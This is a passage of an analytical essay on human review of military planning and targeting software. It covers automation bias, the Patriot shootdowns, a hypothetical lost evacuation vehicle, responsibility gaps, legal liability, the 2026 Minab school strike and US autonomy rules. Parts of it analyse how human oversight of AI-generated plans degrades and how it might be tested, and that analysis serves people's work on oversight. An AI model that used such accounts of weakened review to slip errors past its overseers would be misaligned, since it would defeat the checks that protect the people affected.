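The second shootdown happened under the new procedure. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found White's F/A-18. The procedure gave the director a human checkpoint, and the director used it, but either didn't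 know or had forgotten that lifting the standby order would fire a missile.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes the Army review that followed in 2004. Major General Michael Vane, who prompted it, worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, who worked on the review, blames the organisation more than the crews. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training while teaching them to trust the system without question. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise uses Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system in a case study of how organisational policy affects automation bias.

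*Machine Failing* (2024) includes the Patriot shootdowns among four cases that it traces to the way armed forces develop and buy software. That explanation is compatible with Hawley's, because the first error in both shootdowns came from the software, and training and procedure made it hard for the crews to correct. Two accidents cannot show how often crews accept such errors, but the second shows that an added approval step can fail if people don't understand what they are approving.

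### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice they should follow. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. *Machine Failing* also uses the *Vincennes* to support its argument about software development, so the case is not simply one of crew error.

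Recent evidence of undertrust comes from *Black Box Warfare*, a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This contradicts the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But reluctance is a mistake only if the recommendation was sound, and an officer who hesitates over a strike that would kill many civilians may be exercising the judgement that review is meant to provide. Participants in an experiment also have less reason to hurry than staff under fire.

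Undertrust can make a tool useless before it gives any advice. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that US service members generally doubted the merits of working in teams with machines.

*Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) tested a system that let experts and AI agents plan together in a simulated emergency response. When the researchers hid the AI's reasoning, the experts couldn't check its suggestions, so they ignored them or redid the work. Casualties averaged 119.5, compared with 31.5 for the full system. Making the team communicate through a chat log led to even more casualties, 142.8. How people and software share information may therefore matter at least as much as whether the software shows its reasoning, though these results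 come from the team that designed the system.

The West Point experiment also appears to show widespread undertrust. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably include many trials in which the person was already right and had nothing to change. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so if 44.4 per cent is a share of all trials, cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who usually identified the aircraft correctly themselves. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to wrong advice than of how they respond to correct advice.

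### When review gets worse and results get better

Less vigilant reviewing doesn't always lead to worse plans. Suppose 10 per cent of a machine's plans are bad and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those. Developers then improve the machine until only 3 per cent of its plans are bad, but the reviewers, who now seldom see a mistake, catch only 20 per cent of the bad ones. For simplicity, assume they never reject a good plan.

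| Per 1,000 plans | Original machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans proposed | 100 | 30 |
| Bad plans that reviewers stop | 60 | 6 |
| Bad plans that reviewers accept | 40 | 24 |
| Bad plans as a share of accepted plans | 4.3% | 2.4% |

Units receive fewer bad plans even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching them. Only 3 per cent of accepted plans would be bad even if the reviewers stopped checking altogether, compared with 1.2 per cent if they had stayed as alert as before.

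The fall in vigilance is realistic. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An armed force that counts only bad outcomes would see its record improve and have little reason to look for the decline in checking.

The conclusion can reverse if some errors are much more harmful than others. Suppose that five of every 1,000 plans contain a grave fault, such as sending a convoy through a crowd of refugees, and that the improvements remove only ordinary faults. With the original machine, reviewers miss 38 ordinary faults and two grave ones. With the improved machine, they miss 20 ordinary faults and four grave ones. If each missed ordinary fault kills one person and each missed grave fault kills 20, deaths rise from 78 to 100. The improved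 machine is worse whenever a grave fault does more than nine times the harm of an ordinary one. Developers may well leave grave faults in place because rare faults seldom turn up in their tests.

A flaw that many units share can also reverse the result. If 50 units each receive one plan a night and the original machine's errors are independent, an average of two units set off with a bad plan each night, and ten or more do so on fewer than one night in 10,000. The improved machine's errors might instead come from a shared map that makes all 50 plans bad on 3 per cent of nights. If reviewers in about ten units notice, the other 40 set off. The average falls to 1.2 units a night, but about once a month the force has 40 units in trouble at the same time and too few spare vehicles to help them.

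The force also has more chances to notice a shared flaw. If each of 50 reviewers has a separate 20 per cent chance of spotting the error, the chance that they all miss it is about one in 70,000. The force could let any reviewer's objection pause the software for everyone until someone has checked the objection. But this works only if the reviewers have independent information. If they all compare the plan with the same faulty map, they may all miss the error.

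Stricter checking can also block good plans. Suppose the reviewers who catch 60 per cent of bad plans also refuse 5 per cent of good ones. With the original machine, they stop 60 bad plans and 45 good ones; with the improved machine, they stop 18 bad plans and about 49 good ones. If each refusal leaves a wounded soldier waiting another night, it is reasonable to check somewhat less strictly. Commanders would do better to direct reviewers' attention to the faults that would do the most harm than to demand equal suspicion of every plan.

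### Remedies and their evidence

One common proposal is to have the software explain its recommendation. *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which is promising where people trust the software too little. To help with bad plans, an explanation also has to make people reject them more often, and one that only sounds convincing could make people accept good and bad advice alike. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that make users verify the output independently. They warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

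A list of the plan's assumptions is probably more useful than a paragraph that defends the plan. If the list says "The bridge carries 20 tonnes, according to a survey in March", an officer can check that with the engineers. If it says "The enemy stays at the river", the officer can see that the simulation left out enemy movement. The screen also has to make the consequences of approval clear, which the Patriot procedure did not. CSET notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends consistent designs, especially for systems that will receive upgrades.

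*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that explanations will never be enough in war and that people should become "handlers" of AI systems, like the handlers of military dogs, who learn through long practice when their animal is reliable. The comparison is helpful, but a software update can change a program's behaviour overnight, and a handler's experience may then mislead them. A force that follows this advice would need to let its handlers practise again after every major update.

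Reviewers could also make their own plan before seeing the machine's, which would give them an independent point of comparison. Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much planning first helps. It also takes time, and officers may defend their own plan against a better one. In an emergency, the officer could instead spend one minute writing down what any acceptable plan must do, such as keep the trucks away from the refugees, and then check the machine's plan against that.

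The argument for making software show distinct options is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. If the brigade's software has to show the best truck plan and the best boat plan, the officer at least learns that there is a choice between a higher average and a better worst case. If a rule only required three different plans, the software could meet it with one good plan and two obviously poor ones, which would just make the good one look better. The staff would therefore need to specify which differences matter, such as a different crossing or a different assumption about the enemy.

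Supervisors can test reviewers' attention by inserting known errors into the plans they check. Without such tests, nobody knows whether reviewers catch 60 or 20 per cent of errors, because the ones they miss do not appear in their records. If a supervisor mixes 20 bad plans into a month's work and the reviewer stops four, the estimate is 20 per cent, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 44 per cent. The inserted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making the machine seem less consistently accurate, but this benefit is inferred from Lyell and Coiera's finding rather than observed in planning staffs. The supervisor also needs a reliable way to withdraw any inserted plan that a reviewer accepts, before any unit acts on it.

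Hawley favours long, hands-on training with difficult cases. The Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training before 2003 for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The Army then added incidents like the two shootdowns to the training and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when something unexpected happened. Practising known failures seems to prepare crews for those failures more than for new ones. The Army had also not made training much longer, so this does not show what the longer programme Hawley recommends would achieve.

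### Losing the skill to plan

Review becomes harder over time if officers stop making plans themselves. According to Hawley, people who only monitor an automated system are slower to notice problems and take longer to regain control. Over the years, they may also lose basic proficiency, as has happened to pilots who rely too much on automatic flight controls. Simulators help with routine skills, but they cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most.

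Planning staffs could lose their skills in much the same way. An officer learns that a convoy takes longer to load at night by writing a schedule that allows too little time and seeing it fail. Someone who has only approved schedules may have no reason to doubt the machine's estimate. The first officers to use the software learned to plan without it, so they may check its plans fairly well. Their successors may catch fewer errors even if they follow the same procedure. If the software has improved in the meantime, the force might wrongly credit human review for the good results.

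Some evidence suggests that software can help beginners learn. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a war game at the US Army Command and General Staff College in November 2025, in which AI reportedly led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. The college's faculty have led the Army's introduction of AI into military education, so they are not neutral judges. A good test of their claim would be to give the same novices a new problem without the software and compare their plans with those of students who had trained without it.

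Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) recommends making AI-based war games the default in all of the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year and teaching every field officer to validate and override AI results quickly. These aims may conflict, because students who always plan with the software get less practice in the skills they need to judge it. The college could reserve some exercises for planning by hand and require students to finish a plan after the software fails halfway through.

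Practice in planning without the software also affects whether an officer can refuse the machine's plan. If the staff can't produce another in time, rejecting it may mean leaving the wounded where they are for another night. The commander has formal authority to refuse but will probably approve even a plan that looks doubtful. Regular exercises without the software would show how long the staff need to produce a workable alternative, and therefore how early they must receive the machine's plan for refusal to be realistic.

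## Who is responsible when a delegated plan goes wrong

An officer who cannot realistically refuse a machine's plan may still have to answer for it. In a hypothetical case, a soldier with an abdominal wound needs surgery, and an uncrewed vehicle can take him to hospital by either of the two roads compared earlier. The direct road again gives him the better chance of surviving, 70 per cent against 61, although the software's threat map shows a 15 per cent chance of losing the vehicle there. The software proposes the direct road, and the duty officer approves it after eight seconds. An anti-tank team beside the road destroys the vehicle, and the soldier dies.

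The threat map was 26 hours old. A drone crew had reported the anti-tank team eleven hours before the vehicle left, but in a system the planning software could not read. If the map had shown the team, the estimated chance of losing the vehicle on the direct road would have been 50 per cent and the soldier's estimated chance of surviving 41 per cent, so the software would have proposed the covered road.

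### What each person knew and controlled

Five people or groups could have prevented the death. The data owner here is the intelligence section that maintains the threat map.

| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software treats every map as current, however old it is | Displayed the map's age, or raised the estimated risk on old maps |
| Data owner | The drone crew's report had arrived | Copied the report onto the map |
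| Tester | Every trial used a map less than an hour old | Tried old maps, or approved the software only for fresh ones |
| Commander | Map updates had been late twice that week | Banned old maps, or allowed more time for approval |
| Approving officer | The screen showed one route and a 15 per cent risk, with no date | Phoned the intelligence section, or refused the route |

Everyone involved has an excuse. The developer told users in the manual to update the map every hour. The intelligence section did not know that anyone used its map for evacuations. The tester's instructions covered routes but not data. The commander relied on the test, and the officer was obeying the commander's order to approve evacuations within 30 seconds.

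Any of the five could have saved the soldier by acting differently, so none can claim that their omission made no difference. The commander seems most responsible, having known that updates came late and still set a time limit that left no time for a phone call. But if the intelligence section had hidden the delays, the section would bear much of that blame. An inquiry has to find out who knew the map was old before it can judge anyone.

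### The argument for a gap

Some philosophers think that an inquiry could establish all the facts and still find nobody to hold responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. A learning machine changes its own behaviour during use, so neither can fully predict or control it. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

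In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers who could answer for an atrocity committed by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned users that it could attack the wrong target, and they no longer control its choices once it acts independently. The commander ordered its use but did not control which target it chose. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

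The invented case fits neither argument well. Its software follows a fixed procedure and would always choose the same road from the same map, so the developer could have predicted the result. Matthias's argument would apply better to a planner that revised its own cost map from experience until its engineers could no longer explain why it preferred one road. Sparrow's premise concerns killing in war, not failed attempts to save a life, although the soldier's family is also owed an answer.

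Responsibility can also seem to disappear when many people contribute a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of "many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. The problem predates planning software, but delegating planning to software adds people to the chain, some of whom made their decisions years earlier and in another country.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has mixed up four problems. A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed or punished, as would happen in the invented case if all five excuses were good ones. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain their conduct to those affected, as when the officer cannot tell the soldier's mother why the vehicle took that road. A public accountability gap exists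 when officials cannot give such an explanation to a court, a parliament or the public, perhaps because the software kept no copy of the map it used. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who build and use the system do not recognise or cannot meet their duty to prevent harm, as when nobody takes responsibility for checking the map's age.

These problems need different remedies. Punishing the officer would not tell the family why the software chose the road, and even a full explanation of the route would not show that anyone deserved punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to consider the people and institutions around a machine as well as its software. In their view, the whole arrangement should respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions should be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own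 responsibility for it. The evacuation would fail the second test because the officer did not know how the software treated old maps and the developer did not know how late the brigade's updates were.

### Commanders, ordinary practice and assigned duties

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm because they are in command. People who argue for a responsibility gap assume that commanders lack this control because they don't control the machine itself. Commanders have never controlled a soldier's every movement either, yet people hold them responsible for what they order soldiers to do.

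On this view, to be responsible, the brigade commander only needed to know that vehicles would travel on old maps and that some would probably meet an enemy the map did not show, not which road the software would choose. The commander could have prevented that by suspending the software until updates were on time. Himmelreich's reply works well here because the danger was foreseeable. It is weaker if the software fails in a way that no careful commander could have expected, because a commander can control deployment and still be unable to foresee the failure.

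Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising someone's character and imposing sanctions. People already adapt these practices to young children, organisations and others with only partial control or understanding. He thinks people can adapt them to machines too, and even direct some responses at the machine itself. After the evacuation, the army could withdraw and correct the software, the officer could explain the decision to the family, and the commander could lose the post.

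A defender of the responsibility gap could reply that withdrawing software is maintenance, and that the family wants somebody to deserve the blame. But the family of a soldier who dies when a sound bridge collapses in a flood wants the same thing. If the lack of anyone to blame is not a gap in that case, those who think technology creates a special gap have to explain what the software adds. Their best candidate is Matthias's unpredictable learning machine, but the route planner is not that kind of machine.

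The most practical reply is that an institution can assign the duties in advance. The brigade could require one named officer to certify every six hours that the threat map includes all recent reports, and let that officer suspend the software. If a vehicle is lost, the inquiry can start with that officer. The officer also has a strong reason to chase late updates, which addresses the active responsibility gap. Navies already assign responsibility this way, and a captain can lose command over a grounding that happened while he was asleep.

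Such a post closes the gap only if its holder has enough staff, access and authority. An officer who must certify the map but cannot read the drone crews' reports is formally responsible for something they can't control. Even when the rules require someone to answer for a failure, that person doesn't deserve blame if they took every reasonable step.

### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, blame may fall on the wrong person more often than on nobody. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of a badly designed automated system takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over what it did.

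One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out how the automation had reduced their practice and then returned control to them when the speed sensors failed.

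A later case shows how uneven the legal consequences can be. In 2018 an Uber automated test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised the company's oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Because she was partly at fault, the case shows uneven blame rather than the scapegoating of an innocent person.

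The approving officer in the invented case is in a similar position. The log shows the officer's name beside an approval that took eight seconds, but no log shows the decision not to display the map's age. An inquiry that begins with the log could easily stop at the officer and never examine that decision. To guard against this, safety specialists use a "substitution test", popularised by the psychologist James Reason. They ask whether a similarly qualified person with the same screen, orders and training would probably have done the same. If so, replacing the officer is unlikely to save the next casualty. If most officers would have made the phone call, it is fair to criticise the one who didn't.

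### When nobody did wrong

A quick approval can also be the right decision. Suppose a call to the intelligence section takes three minutes and would reveal any new threat on the direct road. If the casualty's wounds are as dangerous as in the earlier example, the delay lowers his chance of survival by about two percentage points. With the figures above, the call is worth making only if the chance of a new threat is more than about 10 per cent.

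That chance depends on how quickly the map goes out of date. If a new firing position appears beside the road about once a month, a map that is 26 hours old has roughly a 4 per cent chance of missing one, and the officer was right to approve the route in eight seconds. If one appears every five days, the chance is about 20 per cent, and it was a mistake to approve the route without phoning first. The officer probably had no figures for this, but the commander could have asked the intelligence section to estimate them and set a maximum age for the map.

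Even with an up-to-date map, 15 of every 100 vehicles on the direct road would be lost. The officer who sent one of those 15 made the same decision as the officers who sent the other 85. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge someone differently because of results that person could not control. An army that punishes only the unlucky officers will teach the rest to choose the covered road, even though the soldier is more likely to die on it.

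In such a case no blame is left unassigned, because nobody did anything blameworthy. Someone must still explain to the family what the odds were and why waiting was the worse option. The army must also show that the 15 per cent was an honest estimate, since otherwise a force could describe every careless loss as bad luck.

### What the law can reach

International law treats the conduct of soldiers as the conduct of their state. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it is bound by the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which contains almost the same rule. Compensation requires a violation, though nobody has to identify a guilty individual. An army that tries and fails to collect its own wounded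 soldier has probably not committed a violation.

The answer could change if the casualty were a prisoner. The Third Geneva Convention makes the state that holds prisoners responsible for their treatment, regardless of any individual responsibility. The state must evacuate them in conditions similar to those for its own troops. An army that used old maps to evacuate prisoners and current ones to evacuate its own wounded would violate that rule, even if no officer had intended the difference.

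Criminal law requires much more. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew, or "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit those crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a 2026 strike on an Iranian school, describes the stricter test that the Statute applies to civilian superiors, which requires knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information.

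The lower threshold for military commanders makes little difference here because someone under their command must first have committed a crime. Losing one's own ambulance to the enemy is not a war crime, and software cannot commit a crime. Most war crimes under the Statute require intent and knowledge, so a clerk who forgets to update a map does not commit one.

Military law on negligence fits the case better. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty. According to Just Security, a prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The head of the intelligence section might be guilty if orders required prompt updates. The approving officer would have a good defence, since no order required anyone to check the map's age. The American manual for courts-martial also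 excludes failures caused by ineptitude, so an officer who tried hard but lacked the skill to judge the route is not derelict. Article 92 covers only people in uniform, so it would not apply to a civilian developer.

Suing the developer is also difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine co-pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter argued that its escape hatch was badly designed. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The developer would probably be protected if the army had approved a design without a map date, but the defence would be weaker if the army had never considered the question or the developer had concealed what it knew about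 old maps.

Lawsuits can also fail because the claims arise from wartime combat. An American appeals court dismissed claims on this ground in 1992, after relatives of the people killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*, an American soldier's family also can't normally sue the government for a death connected with military service.

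In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation of the law of war although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, which would leave no one to prosecute. She proposes making states pay for such violations without requiring proof of individual guilt, and compares the problem to industrial accidents, which led courts to develop modern liability rules. In a 2022 article, she extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful acts.

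Making states liable would compensate victims without a search for a scapegoat and give governments a financial reason to buy safer systems. But a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense, and few governments are likely to accept liability voluntarily. In 1996, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship had shot down in 1988, but did not accept legal liability.

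The soldier's family lacks information more than money. American families already receive a death gratuity of $100,000 regardless of fault, but they depend on the Army's own inquiry to learn what happened, and its terms can limit what they learn. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American reservists at a command post in Kuwait. The Army's report concluded that its leaders had made every effort to prevent deaths, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. An officer who survived alleges that those leaders ignored warnings about weak defences.

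The inquiry recommended no disciplinary action, but that does not clear the commanders. According to International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*, investigators examined the facts of the attack without deciding whether anyone had committed misconduct, which would have required a different kind of inquiry. Investigators who examined the lost evacuation vehicle in the same way could describe the old map accurately without judging any of the five people in the table.

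### The strike on a school in Minab

The best-documented case of a fatal plan built on old data is the missile attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while other counts are somewhat lower.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) describes an Amnesty International satellite analysis that found a wall separating the two by 2016. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But The Decoder, citing the LA Times, reports that the tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times without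 correcting its entry.

US Central Command then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times (2026) and The Intercept (2026) reported this in March, citing people familiar with the military's preliminary inquiry. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported a more serious allegation from CNN's sources, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

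This allegation matters because it concerns what the commanders knew. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets. Public accounts do not make clear whether an alert concerned the school building specifically or old data in general. A warning about that building would be much stronger evidence against whoever dismissed it than a general notice that appeared beside hundreds of targets.

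### The part that AI played

The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's Claude model built in, during the campaign. Military Times reports that the system ranked targets, drafted legal justifications, and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it.

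Early accounts of the Iran school strike blamed people. Officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and former officials told Semafor that humans had supplied Maven with old data. By October, the Pentagon's investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

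Both accounts can be right. The false entry was older than the campaign, so the strike did not require AI to invent a target. Reliance on AI could still have made people less likely to check the entry, or sped up the process until nobody had time to. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It is also unclear whether Maven or Claude ranked this building, or what any operator saw on the screen.

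Speed is a poor excuse for using such old data on a fixed building. Spending half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. Difficult targets may take longer, but planners could have started before the war, and the school's playground and painted walls were visible in satellite images.

### Findings, allegations and a report still withheld

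Just Security distinguishes the legality of the strike from individual guilt. The law requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target. Under the American approach, a reasonable, good-faith mistake can satisfy the law, but relying on an entry years out of date is hard to call reasonable. Legal review would not have caught the error if the lawyers saw only the same entry. Just Security considers negligent dereliction a more realistic charge than a war crime, which it thinks is unlikely to be prosecuted because nobody in the chain seems to have known about the school.

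That analysis came before CNN's report about the warnings. If commanders knew an entry might be wrong and chose not to check, their conduct looks closer to recklessness than an honest mistake, though this would not show that they intended to hit a school. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not a "blameless mistake".

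In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission said American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Arab News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof is lower than that for a criminal conviction. A prosecutor would also have to show that recklessness is enough for the offence charged. Some international judges have accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge.

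| Claim | Who supports it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| American forces hit the school | Preliminary US inquiry, weapons experts, UN mission | Strong evidence, but no formal US acceptance of blame |
| The target data were years out of date | Officials familiar with the inquiry, satellite images | Strong evidence |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Anonymous sources cited by Cohen | Allegation |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry | Reported finding, unpublished |
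| An AI system chose the school | None of these sources; members of Congress raised the question | Not established |
| The strike was a war crime | UN mission | Published finding, not a court judgment |

The Pentagon should be able to replace several of these entries with firmer ones. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon's formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, but the command kept them. By early July, the command had also not ordered the usual detailed intelligence review, according to Cohen. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

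That could plausibly explain a long investigation, but sources told Bloomberg in October that the report had been almost complete for months and that officials intended to withhold it at least until after the November elections. The Russian news site 72news reported on 22 November that officials had still not named the causes. The lack of public accountability in this case therefore seems to come more from officials not publishing what they know than from software that nobody can explain.

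Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to hand over its investigation. In June, senators sought to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until it did (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so that deadline has not started.

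## Which rules cover planning and rescue systems

The lost evacuation vehicle in the invented case was unarmed, and its software chose a road rather than a target. Governments have written most of their rules on military autonomy for weapons, so few of those rules apply to the choice that led to the soldier's death. The law of war, including the duties to collect the wounded and to take feasible precautions in attack, applies whatever software a staff uses, but it does not require an army to record how old its map was or who set the weights in its route planner.

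### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), whose latest public edition dates from January 2023. It requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

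Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before units receive them. The deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive's scope clause excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a search drone without weapons or a robot built only to carry casualties. If soldiers added a self-aiming machine gun to the robot, reviewers would have to examine how the robot selected targets, but would have much less reason to examine how it chose between two roads.

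The directive has no separate category for planning software. A 2025 Congressional Research Service report found that the directive focuses on how people using an autonomous weapon decide which targets to select and engage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software can still fall under the directive as part of a weapon. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to alert an operator to possible targets and rank them, and a Senate bill on GovInfo defines such weapons similarly. The directive therefore covers the Patriot's classification software, which is part of a missile system. It probably doesn't cover a separate program at headquarters that ranks buildings for the next day's strikes, although its mistakes can be just as deadly.

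*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence that leads from a sensor to a strike, as a weapon system. Targeting software would then be subject to review before use. Such a definition would be hard to limit. The fault at Minab lay in a database entry, and a definition wide enough to include the database might also include weather forecasts and street maps. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Neither approach would cover the evacuation vehicle, because its software had no target.

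### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new edition of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it, and must review the directive every year. It does not appear to have published a new edition by early December, though it may have issued one privately, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what, if anything, has changed.

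The Pentagon is setting up a command for uncrewed systems and wants it operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines for career fields in robotics and for choosing a commander, but none for a revised directive.

Trump's memorandum is broader than the directive. It applies to AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies and uses the US legal definition of AI, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A route planner that minimises a weighted sum of time and risk qualifies even if it uses no machine learning. Agencies must therefore ensure it is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action.

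That is the broadest current American requirement for rescue software, but it is so general that an agency could meet it without recording why the software chose a particular road. The memorandum's accountability section covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and the duty it places on commanders refers to those obligations. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include the analysis of technical malfunctions, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. There may be more in a classified annex.

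The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. A replacement governance policy was due within the same 90 days.

The Pentagon's principles for AI also apply beyond weapons. In the department's 2020 wording, AI should be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An inquiry into the lost vehicle would need much of this, but a principle is easier to ignore than an order. A 2021 Pentagon memo turned the principles into six tenets for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, said the memo was "not a department instruction".

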